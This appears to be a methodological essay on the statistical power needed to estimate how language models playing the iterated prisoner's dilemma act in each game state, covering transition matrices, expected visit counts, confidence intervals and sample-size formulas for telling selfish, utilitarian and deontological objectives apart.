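# Statistical power for estimating how game-playing language models act in each game state

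## Why the rarely visited states matter for telling objectives apart

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repetition complicates the choice because a player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. An experimenter can have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, play the game by putting the rules and the earlier moves in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move.

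Researchers run such games partly to learn a model's objective, meaning whatever its choices tend to bring about, which might be points for itself, points for both players, or compliance with a rule such as "do not betray someone who has just cooperated". The objective is more useful than the score for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere. A model that cooperates because cooperation currently earns it points, for example, will presumably stop once it no longer does. But several objectives lead to the same moves in the most common situations, and to different moves only in situations that may come up a handful of times. More data can reduce the statistical part of this difficulty, but not the rest.

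### The game, its states and the terms for measuring play

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the game with the payoffs below. The model's points come first in each pair.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Model defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two rows show that, whatever the opponent does, a model that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and adds 3 to the opponent's score. Those two numbers are enough to work out what each objective requires.

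A state is the situation a player faces when choosing an action, which here consists of both players' moves in the previous round. The four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the model's own move written first. In CD, for example, the model has just cooperated and its opponent has just defected. The state-conditional action rate is the probability that the model takes a given action in a given state. Game theorists have long described players this way. In *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, McAvoy and Nowak (2019) write a "memory-one" strategy as the probability of cooperating in the first round, followed by the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, so its probabilities of cooperating in the four states are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

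The prompt that Tennant and colleagues used shows the model only the previous round, so the state captures all the history the model sees. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) instead gives the model the ten most recent rounds, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) gives it the whole record when it keeps the same partner. In those studies, a rate for CD averages over very different histories, such as a first defection after long cooperation and another defection after repeated retaliation.

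Experimenters estimate a state-conditional action rate by counting the model's moves in that state. An episode is one complete play of the game. Chaipat and colleagues use episodes of thirty rounds, Gao and Raffo use a hundred, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses ten. A visit is one occasion on which the model must choose in a given state. The state depends on the previous round, so the first round does not count as a visit, and a ten-round episode contains nine visits in total across the four states.

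The counts also depend on choices outside the game, namely the training run, the wording and the temperature. A training run is one model, trained with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). A different seed may give a model that plays differently. A wording is one of several prompts that describe the same game and state in different words, labels or order. For instance, Tennant and colleagues labelled the moves "action1" and "action2", and Gao and Raffo labelled them blue and yellow, so that the model would be less likely to recognise a famous puzzle. Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, or fragment of text, as it writes.

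The target quantity is the rate a study sets out to estimate across a specified set of prompts, temperatures, opponents and training runs. An estimate is the value calculated from the sample. If a model visits CD eight times and defects on six of them, the estimated defection rate is 75%. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Even if the eight visits are independent, the interval here runs from roughly 41% to 93%, so the model might retaliate nearly always or less than half the time. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists.

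### What each objective requires in each state

The rewards come from earlier work on much simpler learning programs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote several moral theories as reward functions, that is, rules that turn each move into a number which training then tries to make as large as possible. Three of them matter most here:

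- The selfish reward is the player's own payoff in the round.
- The deontological reward, after the branch of ethics that judges acts by rules, is −ξ if the player defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The penalty ξ is a positive number, which the 2023 paper set at 5.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs in the round.

A selfish player who considers only the current round defects in every state, because defecting always earns 1 point more. A utilitarian player cooperates in every state, because cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives the opponent 3, a net gain of 2. This raises the joint total from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects.

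The deontological reward determines the player's best move in only half the states. In CC and DC, the opponent has just cooperated, so defecting incurs a penalty of ξ and the player cooperates. In CD and DD, the reward is 0 for either move. Future rewards don't break this tie, because the highest possible total is zero and a player can reach it from any state by cooperating whenever the opponent has just cooperated, whatever it does after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation therefore both earn the maximum, though only tit-for-tat retaliates.

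Another type of player, the strategist, wants only its own points but also counts those from future rounds. It weighs each round γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A chance that the game will end has the same effect. The prompt in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gives a 70% chance of at least one more round, which amounts to γ = 0.7 for a player with no other reason to discount the future.

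Put the strategist opposite tit-for-tat. Cooperating now costs 1 point. It also makes the opponent cooperate in the next round, and an opponent's cooperation is always worth 3 points more than its defection, so the benefit is 3γ. The strategist therefore cooperates whenever 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. Nothing in this calculation refers to the state, so the answer is the same in all four: cooperate after CC, and also after CD and DD, where a cooperative move restores peace. (The threshold belongs to this payoff table. If lone defection pays 5 points instead of 4, as in the prompt with the 70% chance, sustained cooperation against tit-for-tat requires γ of at least 2/3, which 0.7 only just clears.)

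| Objective | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, current round only | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Own payoff, far-sighted, facing tit-for-tat, γ > 1/3 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Own payoff, far-sighted, facing an opponent that never reacts | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Deontological | cooperate | either | cooperate | either |
| Utilitarian | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
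| Own payoff plus deontological penalty, current round only, ξ > 1 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |

The last row is a fourth reward that Tennant and colleagues used to train their language model. It adds the penalty to the player's own payoff. Defecting then always gains 1 point, but it also loses ξ if the opponent has just cooperated, so the reward favours exactly the tit-for-tat pattern. It is the only objective in the table that both favours cooperating with a cooperator and requires retaliation.

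### Cooperation after cooperation is weak evidence

In the CC and DC states, the deontological player, the utilitarian and the strategist facing tit-for-tat all cooperate. A high cooperation rate in those states is evidence against a player seeking immediate points and against one who has worked out that the opponent never reacts, but it doesn't distinguish among the remaining objectives.

Even a long record can leave most states unvisited. Gao and Raffo had five small open models each play a hundred rounds with the payoffs above, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct cooperated in every round and scored 300 points. A cooperator earns 3 points only if the other side cooperates too, so its partner must also have cooperated every time. The episode therefore has 99 visits to CC and none to any other state. This record would fit a model that cares about the joint total, one that obeys the rule against betraying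 cooperators, one that cooperates out of self-interest because its partner reciprocates, or one that simply has a habit of answering "blue".

Total scores do not distinguish the objectives any better. In the 2023 experiments, the programs learned by playing each other over 10,000 rounds. Tennant and colleagues found that the deontological learner and a learner rewarded for every cooperative move both achieved the highest joint return just as well as the utilitarian learner, which aimed at it directly. Studies of language models still often report only aggregates. For example, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* varies the prompt format with some care but measures outcomes in the game only as average payoff and overall cooperation rate.

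*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that players with matching totals can differ in their conditional behaviour. The researchers placed language models in a networked version of the game that people had played before, with different payoffs and several neighbours per player. From nine models, they picked the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the human level. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had, but it responded differently from people to what its neighbours had just done.

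### After a defection, the evidence is lopsided

That leaves CD and DD, where the utilitarian cooperates and the deontological player may do either. Defection in these states is more informative than cooperation, which is consistent with both objectives.

Suppose the model defects on 70% of its visits. A utilitarian player has no reason to do this. Sampling randomness or a misread prompt could explain an occasional defection but is unlikely to explain a majority, so the finding is strong evidence against the utilitarian objective. It does not establish the deontological objective, which permits retaliation but does not require it. The combined reward in the last row of the table does require retaliation, as does simple imitation of tit-for-tat.

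Even the strategist may retaliate if it is mistaken about its opponent. Chaipat and colleagues asked their model, at successive points in its written reasoning, what kind of opponent it was facing. In games against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong answer. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly concluded that the opponent always defects, and its own probability of defecting rose above one half. Defection in DD can therefore come from self-interest and a wrong guess about the opponent, without any moral rule.

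Suppose the model cooperates on nearly all its visits to CD and DD. This fits both objectives, because the utilitarian objective requires cooperation in these states and the deontological reward is the same for either move.

One could object that a player with no preference should cooperate half the time, so steady cooperation would count against the deontological objective after all. A standard model of imperfect choice, the "Boltzmann-rational" policy, supports this objection. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this policy, among other types of behaviour, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under the policy, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the long-run advantage of cooperating over defecting and β is a positive number that measures how consistently the player picks the better move. When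 Δ = 0, the probability is exactly one half for any β.

The 2023 experiments give good reason to doubt that prediction. When the deontological learner met the selfish one, which had settled on permanent defection, it ended up in CD. Both moves earned it the same reward there, yet it cooperated in all 100 repetitions. The reward in that state cannot have determined the choice, so some other feature of the learning process did. A language model starts with far more than those programs did, including any leaning towards cooperation it had before anyone trained it on games. Three of Gao and Raffo's five models cooperated in at least 87% of rounds with no moral training for the purpose. Such a leaning may well survive in states where the reward favours neither move, and training the model to cooperate in CC and DC may strengthen it in neighbouring states too.

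Consistent cooperation is still some evidence for the utilitarian objective, which makes the riskier prediction, but the strength of that evidence depends on what one assumes about a deontological player. Suppose the model cooperates on all ten visits. If one assumes beforehand that a deontological player is equally likely to have any cooperation rate from 0 to 100%, the chance of ten cooperations is 1 in 11, compared with nearly 1 for a consistent utilitarian, so the data favour the utilitarian by about eleven to one. If one instead expects a deontological player to keep a strong habit of cooperating, the ratio falls to almost one to one.

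### Too few data, or no difference to find

Two separate obstacles stand between a record of play and a conclusion about objectives, and only one of them yields to a larger sample.

Against tit-for-tat, the utilitarian and the strategist choose the same move in all four states, and allowing for imperfect choice does not help tell them apart. A utilitarian looking at the current round has Δ = 2 in every state, so with β = 1 it cooperates 88% of the time. A strategist with γ = 0.9 has Δ = 3γ − 1 = 1.7 in every state, so with β slightly below 1.2 it also cooperates 88% of the time. Because β is not known in advance, a million episodes against tit-for-tat would separate the two no better than ten. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that if two reward functions induce the same behaviour, "no amount of expert demonstrations can distinguish them", and the data identify at best a group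 of rewards.

They also note that such ambiguity is sometimes harmless, because all the rewards in the group may lead to the same result in the intended use. If a model only ever played against tit-for-tat, it would hardly matter whether it cooperated out of kindness or calculation, but few models will face only that strategy.

Changing the opponent separates these two objectives. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity, and in this game a new opponent amounts to a new task. Against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, the utilitarian continues to cooperate, while the strategist no longer gains anything by cooperating and should defect. Chaipat and colleagues illustrate a thirty-round game against such an opponent, played by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model cooperated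 for seven rounds, then defected in the eighth and in every round after it. It therefore visited CC seven times, cooperating on six of those visits, and then visited DC 22 times without cooperating. The first seven rounds are consistent with any of the cooperative objectives. The rest fit neither the deontological nor the utilitarian one, and the opponent did not have to defect to reveal this. The illustrated game was not unusual, since across fifty games against the same opponent the model defected with high probability in most rounds.

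The other obstacle is low statistical power. Suppose two models both cooperate with cooperators, but in CD one never defects and the other defects on 20% of its visits. With three visits to CD, the second model has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of never defecting there, which would make it look identical to the first. With twenty visits, that chance drops to about 1%. The number of rounds a study reports doesn't show how many of them were visits to CD. If the peaceful Qwen game had continued in the same way for another hundred rounds, it would have added a hundred visits to CC and none to CD.

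Whether more visits help to tell two objectives apart can depend on the model's own behaviour. When the choice is between the utilitarian and deontological objectives and the model usually retaliates, the problem is statistical power, because enough visits to CD and DD will show a defection rate that no utilitarian would have. If the model always forgives, more visits will measure its forgiveness more precisely, but both objectives will still fit.

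## How often ordinary play reaches each state

Researchers choose the number and length of episodes, but how often the model visits CD depends on its own choices, its opponent's choices, and chance. If both players react only to the previous round, researchers can quickly calculate the average number of visits before running any episodes.

### From two strategies to a count of visits

Each player's memory-one strategy gives their probability of cooperating next in each state. The players move simultaneously, so multiplying the probabilities of their moves gives the probability of each possible next state. Each player's own move is listed first, so the model's CD is the opponent's DC. McAvoy and Nowak arrange the sixteen products in a transition matrix, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

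Take an invented model that cooperates with probability 0.99 after CC, 0.2 after CD, 0.4 after DC and 0.1 after DD, and let it play tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat repeats whatever the model did last, which makes half of the entries zero:

| Current state | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **DC** | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
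| **DD** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If both players cooperate in the first round, the model always faces CC in the second. In the third, it faces CC with probability 0.99 and DC with probability 0.01. Applying the matrix again gives fourth-round probabilities of 0.9801 for CC, 0.004 for CD, 0.0099 for DC and 0.006 for DD. CD first appears in the fourth round because tit-for-tat defects only after the model does.

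A state's expected number of visits in a ten-round episode is the sum of its probabilities over rounds two to ten. In matrix notation, the expected visits to the four states are s(I + M + M² + … + M⁸), where M is the transition matrix, I is the identity matrix and s = (1, 0, 0, 0) starts the model in CC. This gives about 8.67 visits to CC, 0.05 to CD, 0.11 to DC and 0.17 to DD, or nine in total.

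At 0.05 visits per episode, it takes about 2,000 episodes, or 20,000 rounds, on average to collect 100 visits to CD. About 96% of episodes never reach CD, and the rest reach it 1.3 times on average, so the 100 visits would come from roughly 76 episodes. A study of 20 episodes has a 46% chance of containing no visits to CD.

Against tit-for-tat, a model that cooperates more reliably reaches CD less often, so an experimenter learns less about how it responds to defection from the same number of episodes. If the model defects after CC once in a thousand visits instead of once in a hundred, it takes nearly 20,000 episodes to collect 100 visits to CD.

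### The opponent determines which states come up

The same calculation works for other opponents. In the table below, the invented model, the ten rounds and the opening round of mutual cooperation stay the same, and only the opponent's play from the second round on changes.

| Opponent | CC | CD | DC | DD | Episodes for 100 visits to CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 8.84 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | no number is enough |
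| Tit-for-tat | 8.67 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 | about 2,000 |
| A copy of the model | 8.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 | about 660 |
| Tit-for-tat, with 10% of its moves flipped | 6.44 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.98 | about 110 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.87 | 0 | 6.13 | about 54 |
| Cooperates or defects at random, half the time each | 2.99 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.01 | about 50 |

With the same model, the random opponent produces forty times as many visits to CD as tit-for-tat does. It also produces slightly more than the constant defector, against which the model soon moves to DD and stays there most of the time. Of these opponents, only the random one covers all four states about evenly.

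Games between copies of one model are popular because they need no scripted opponent, but they yield few observations of CD. They can also hide whether a model adapts, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes for a different game. In that game, six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds and may lose their savings if the pool misses its target. When copies of one model fill all six seats, a model that adapts to the stakes can leave the same record as one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore also placed single models with five scripted partners, who either never contributed, which put the target out of reach, or contributed the maximum, which met the target without the model's help. A player seeking its own payoff should contribute nothing in either case, but none of the five models tested consistently did so. Games between copies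 would have produced these situations less reliably.

Adding random errors to moves is a gentler way to make play reach more states. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* flipped each player's intended move with probability 10%. For payoff-seeking players, it estimated the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection at 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) when they could not exchange messages and 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) when they could. These intervals are narrow enough to show a difference, although each pairing of players had only fifteen games per condition.

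However, flipping moves can change the behavior being measured. A player who knows that moves can be flipped has a reason to treat a defection as an accident, so its rate may differ with and without noise. When the experimenter also flips the model's own moves, the rate should count the moves the model chose, not the moves recorded after flipping.

### Short episodes are not samples of the long run

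Theoretical work on memory-one strategies usually concerns the long run. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) calculate scores from the stationary distribution, which is the shares of time in each state that the transition matrix leaves unchanged. For the invented model against tit-for-tat, those shares are 20/28 for CC, 1/28 each for CD and DC, and 6/28 for DD.

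Multiplying these shares by nine gives an estimate of 0.32 visits to CD per ten-round episode, more than six times the true figure. An experimenter who relied on it would run about 311 episodes to get 100 visits, but would get only about fifteen. The estimate is too high because every episode starts in CC, where this model cooperates for a hundred rounds on average before it first defects, so most ten-round episodes end before it defects at all.

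The long-run shares are much more accurate against the random opponent, because random moves quickly erase the influence of the friendly start. They predict 1.72 visits to CD per episode, and the actual number is 1.99. McAvoy and Nowak note that the starting point is guaranteed to stop mattering in the long run if all the players' probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The invented model still moves among all four states against tit-for-tat, but two tit-for-tat players who start in CC stay there forever.

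Longer episodes reach CD more often per round when the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A 30-round episode gives 0.40 expected visits, and a 100-round episode gives 2.56. About 39 of the 100-round episodes, or 3,900 rounds in all, give as many expected visits as the 20,000 rounds of short play. However, these visits come from fewer separate games, and many occur late in a long history, so they may carry less information than the same number spread over more games.

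In some experiments, each game ends at random. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, a 2021 paper on memory-one play, uses λ for the probability that the game continues for another round. The expected visits are λs(I − λM)⁻¹, where the exponent denotes the matrix inverse. With λ = 0.95, a game lasts twenty rounds on average, and the invented model visits CD an average of 0.28 times per game, compared with 0.19 in games of exactly twenty rounds. Much of the increase comes from a few unusually long games.

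### No visits means no estimate

In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) estimated the four cooperation rates from records of play by small programs whose true rates they knew. In one twenty-round game, a program that cooperated with probability 8/9 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 1/3 after DC and 0 after DD faced an opponent that alternated between cooperating and defecting. The program cooperated on 2 of 2 visits to CC, 1 of 5 to CD, 3 of 8 to DC and 0 of 4 to DD, so its estimated rate for CD was 20%, while the true rate was 50%.

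That game at least reached every state, but against an opponent that always cooperates, CD and DD never occur, so the cooperation rate after each is zero out of zero. Recording this as 0% would imply that the model never cooperates after its opponent defects. Knight and colleagues instead filled such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate, or suggested adding noise to the game to prevent them. Filling the gaps was reasonable for their purpose of classifying a program's general style from a complete set of four numbers, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how a model responds to defection. If the invented model and its opponent cooperated throughout an episode, this method would put the model's cooperation rate after CD at 100%, when the true rate is 20%.

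If play never reaches a state, leaving its rate blank is more accurate than entering a number, because any rate from 0 to 100% is consistent with no visits. To get data on that state, an experimenter can change the opponent, add errors, or write the earlier rounds into the prompt instead of waiting for play to produce them.

Knight and colleagues could also compensate for rarely reached states by playing many rounds, which is expensive with language models. They ran matches of 2,000 rounds and repeated each one sixty times, giving 120,000 rounds for every pair of programs.

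### One state can contain many histories

The calculation so far assumes that the model reacts only to the previous round. Most language models in these experiments see earlier rounds too. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also use more than the last round. For such players, the rate after CD is an average over different histories that end in CD.

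Press and Dyson proved that, against a given opponent with a one-round memory, a player with a long memory can be replaced by a one-round strategy that produces the same average results. Each of that strategy's four rates averages the long-memory player's choices over older histories, weighted by how often each history occurs. Those frequencies depend partly on the opponent, so a new opponent can change the four rates even if the model's policy stays the same. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, a 2013 discussion of the proof, adds that the long-memory player cannot know before the game begins which outcomes to average over.

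The change can be large. Suppose, for example, that a model always cooperates after its opponent has cooperated. It cooperates 80% of the time after a defection that follows cooperation, and 10% of the time after two defections in a row. Suppose also that it plays two opponents that ignore its moves, one defecting at random in 10% of rounds and the other in 90%.

| | Opponent defects 10% of the time | Opponent defects 90% of the time |
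|---|---|---|
| CD visits that follow a single defection | 92% | 40% |
| CD visits that follow two or more in a row | 8% | 60% |
| Cooperation rate after CD | 75% | 38% |

An experimenter who compared the two rates might conclude that the model has a harsher policy towards the second opponent, even though it follows the same rule with both. Running more episodes would make the estimates of 75% and 38% more precise but would not correct this mistake.

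This problem is especially awkward with tit-for-tat, which defects only if the model defected in the round before. Every visit to CD therefore comes just after the opponent has punished the model's own defection. With a random opponent, many visits to CD follow an unprovoked defection. A model that distinguishes deserved punishment from betrayal could have very different rates in the two cases, and an experiment with only tit-for-tat would never measure its response to betrayal.

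There is good evidence that history matters to at least one model in this way. Chaipat and colleagues probed the model's written reasoning and found that, for all five opponents, changes in its guess about the opponent predicted later changes in its leaning towards defection better than the reverse. Because the guess depends on earlier rounds, two visits to CD could easily begin with different guesses.

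A model's action can also depend on the round number. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. If a model cooperates at every visit to CC except in the last round, and its opponent always cooperates, its measured cooperation rate after CC is 8/9, or 89%, in a ten-round game and 99% in a hundred-round game, though its policy is the same in both.

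Splitting states more finely would separate some of these cases, but it would leave fewer visits to each state. Remembering two rounds gives sixteen possible outcomes, as Glynatsi and colleagues note. Combining states gives more visits to each, but it can hide frequent cooperation in one of them. Affonso reports a 4.5% rate of cooperation for Claude Opus 4.6 after any defection by the opponent, which merges CD with DD. Suppose a model opens with cooperation against a constant defector, then cooperates after half of its visits to CD and never after DD. Over ten rounds it will average about two visits to CD and seven to DD, so its combined rate will be only 11%.

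### How many episodes recent studies run

Recent experiments vary widely in size. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exchanging strings of numbers helped GPT-4o agents with assigned cooperative or selfish personalities coordinate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. The table lists the number of episodes in each study's smallest experimental condition, such as one pairing of players under one set of rules. The last column shows how many times the invented model would reach CD against tit-for-tat in the same number of episodes and rounds.

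| Study | Rounds per episode | Episodes per condition | Expected visits to CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso, most recent large models | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Affonso, other models | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Buscemi and colleagues | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* | 30 | 15 | 6, without its noise |
| Singh and colleagues, fixed length | 50 | 20 | 19 |
| Chaipat and colleagues | 30 | 50 | 20 |

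Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 episodes in total, with ten per condition in their pool game, which has no CD state. Such large totals are common but usually cover many conditions.

The last column describes the invented model and does not estimate what these studies observed. Models that defect more often than the invented one would reach CD more often, as would models facing more hostile opponents. For example, Affonso used thirteen scripted opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. With one episode against each, a model makes 117 state visits in total, but it cannot reach CD against the always-cooperating opponent and may well never reach it against tit-for-tat. Most of the evidence in such data on how a cooperative model responds to defection will come from opponents programmed to defect whatever the model does.

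## How many visits a reliable estimate or comparison needs

The two largest designs in the last table would each give the invented model about twenty visits to CD, which is enough for some conclusions and far too few for others. The calculations below treat visits as independent draws with the same probability. In practice, visits from the same episode, wording or training run tend to be similar, so the number of visits needed is usually higher than calculated.

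### Intervals for a single rate

The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of visits. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed (bell-shaped). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends standard errors based on this theorem for tests of language models, mostly for tests with many questions.

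With few visits, the formula can give misleading or impossible intervals. If a model never cooperates in 25 visits to CD, p̂ and the margin of error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 25 visits can't rule out that the model sometimes cooperates there. For the model that defected on six of eight visits, the upper limit is 105%. Both failures happen because the formula calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, which is unreliable in a small sample.

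Three other intervals avoid this problem:

- The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, but calculates the standard error from θ. With z = 1.96, its limits are [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit does the same for high counts.
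- The simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k cooperations in n visits, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

| Method | 0 of 25 visits | 6 of 8 | 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal approximation** | 0% to 0% | 45% to 105% | 40% to 60% |
| **Wilson** | 0% to 13.3% | 41% to 93% | 40% to 60% |
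| **Clopper-Pearson** | 0% to 13.7% | 35% to 97% | 40% to 60% |
| **Bayesian (beta)** | 0.1% to 13.2% | 40% to 93% | 40% to 60% |

The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for cooperating on 0 of 25 visits is 13.7%. A model that cooperates with probability θ has a (1 − θ)²⁵ chance of never cooperating in 25 visits, and this equals 0.025 when θ is 13.7%. Retaliating on all 25 visits is therefore compatible with forgiving about one defection in seven, but it rules out the invented model's 20%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 visits without cooperation, and lowering it below 1% would take 368. At 0.05 visits per episode, 25, 72 and 368 visits take about 500, 1,440 and 7,360 episodes.

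Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. The 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

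Rates in games are often close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is least accurate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of an extreme. The normal-approximation interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 observations and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94% and 96%. The normal-approximation interval misses so often because, if the true rate is 2%, 15 visits contain no cooperation 74% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 0%.

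The Wilson interval is a good default for most estimates of how often a model takes an action in a given state. The Clopper-Pearson interval is better when wrongly excluding the true rate would be a serious mistake, because its coverage never falls below the stated level. The Bayesian interval has the small advantage of working even for a state with no visits, where it runs from 2.5% to 97.5%.

A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Estimating a rate near 50% to within plus or minus ten percentage points takes about 96 visits, or more than 1,900 episodes at 0.05 visits per episode. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. In four of the six designs tabulated earlier, the invented model would average fewer than 15 visits to CD.

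### Comparing two models in one state

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models cooperate at different rates after CD. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would arise no more than 5% of the time between models with equal rates. For 80% power, the number of visits each model needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

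where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Miller gives a more general formula for questions that vary in difficulty, which reduces to this one if every visit to the state has the same probability of cooperation.

| True rates | Visits per model | Episodes per model, at 0.05 visits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 17 | 340 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 36 | 720 |
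| 0.7 and 0.5 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 385 | 7,700 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 197 | 3,940 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 432 | 8,640 |

The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of visits needed. A doubling can also be hard to detect when the rates are small. A model that cooperates 10% of the time is twice as forgiving as one that cooperates 5% of the time, but the gap is only five percentage points.

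The episode counts assume that both models reach CD as rarely as the invented model does against tit-for-tat. Against the random opponent, 385 visits would take only 194 episodes, but the game histories leading up to those visits would differ.

The smallest numbers in the table are somewhat too low because the formula uses the normal approximation. Fisher's exact test, which avoids this approximation and is conservative, needs about 45 visits per model instead of 36 to distinguish 0.8 from 0.5.

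Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The researcher draws many values from each model's beta distribution, subtracts one model's values from the other's, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If one model cooperates on 12 of 20 visits and the other on 10 of 20, the interval runs from about −20 to +38 percentage points. The first model has the higher rate in about 73% of the draws, so 20 visits per model provide little evidence about a gap of this size.

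The formula can also give the smallest gap that a given number of visits can detect with 80% power. If each model has 20 visits and one cooperates half the time, the other must cooperate nearly 88% of the time for the study to detect the difference with that power. A study of that size would usually miss smaller gaps.

### A rate, a contrast, and a difference between contrasts

A cooperation rate of 30% after CD could come from a model that retaliates, or from one that cooperates 30% of the time in every state. To show that the opponent's defection changes the model's behaviour, a researcher must compare states, for example by subtracting the cooperation rate after CD from the rate after CC. To show that defection changes one model's behaviour more than another's, the researcher must compare that difference between the two models.

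Each cell, meaning one state in one model, adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the result. The table shows how many visits are needed to detect a ten-point effect with 80% power when all the rates are near 50%.

| Claim | Cells | Visits per cell | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's rate in one state differs from a fixed value | 1 | 197 | 197 |
| One model's rates differ between two states | 2 | 393 | 786 |
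| The contrast between two states differs between two models | 4 | 785 | 3,140 |

Detecting a difference between two models' contrasts takes twice as many visits per cell as detecting a contrast of the same size within one model, and four times as many visits in total. In practice, the difference between models is often also smaller than the contrast within one. If cooperation falls by 20 points in one model and 10 in the other, about 99 visits per cell are usually enough to detect the 20-point drop, but detecting the 10-point difference between the drops takes 785 per cell.

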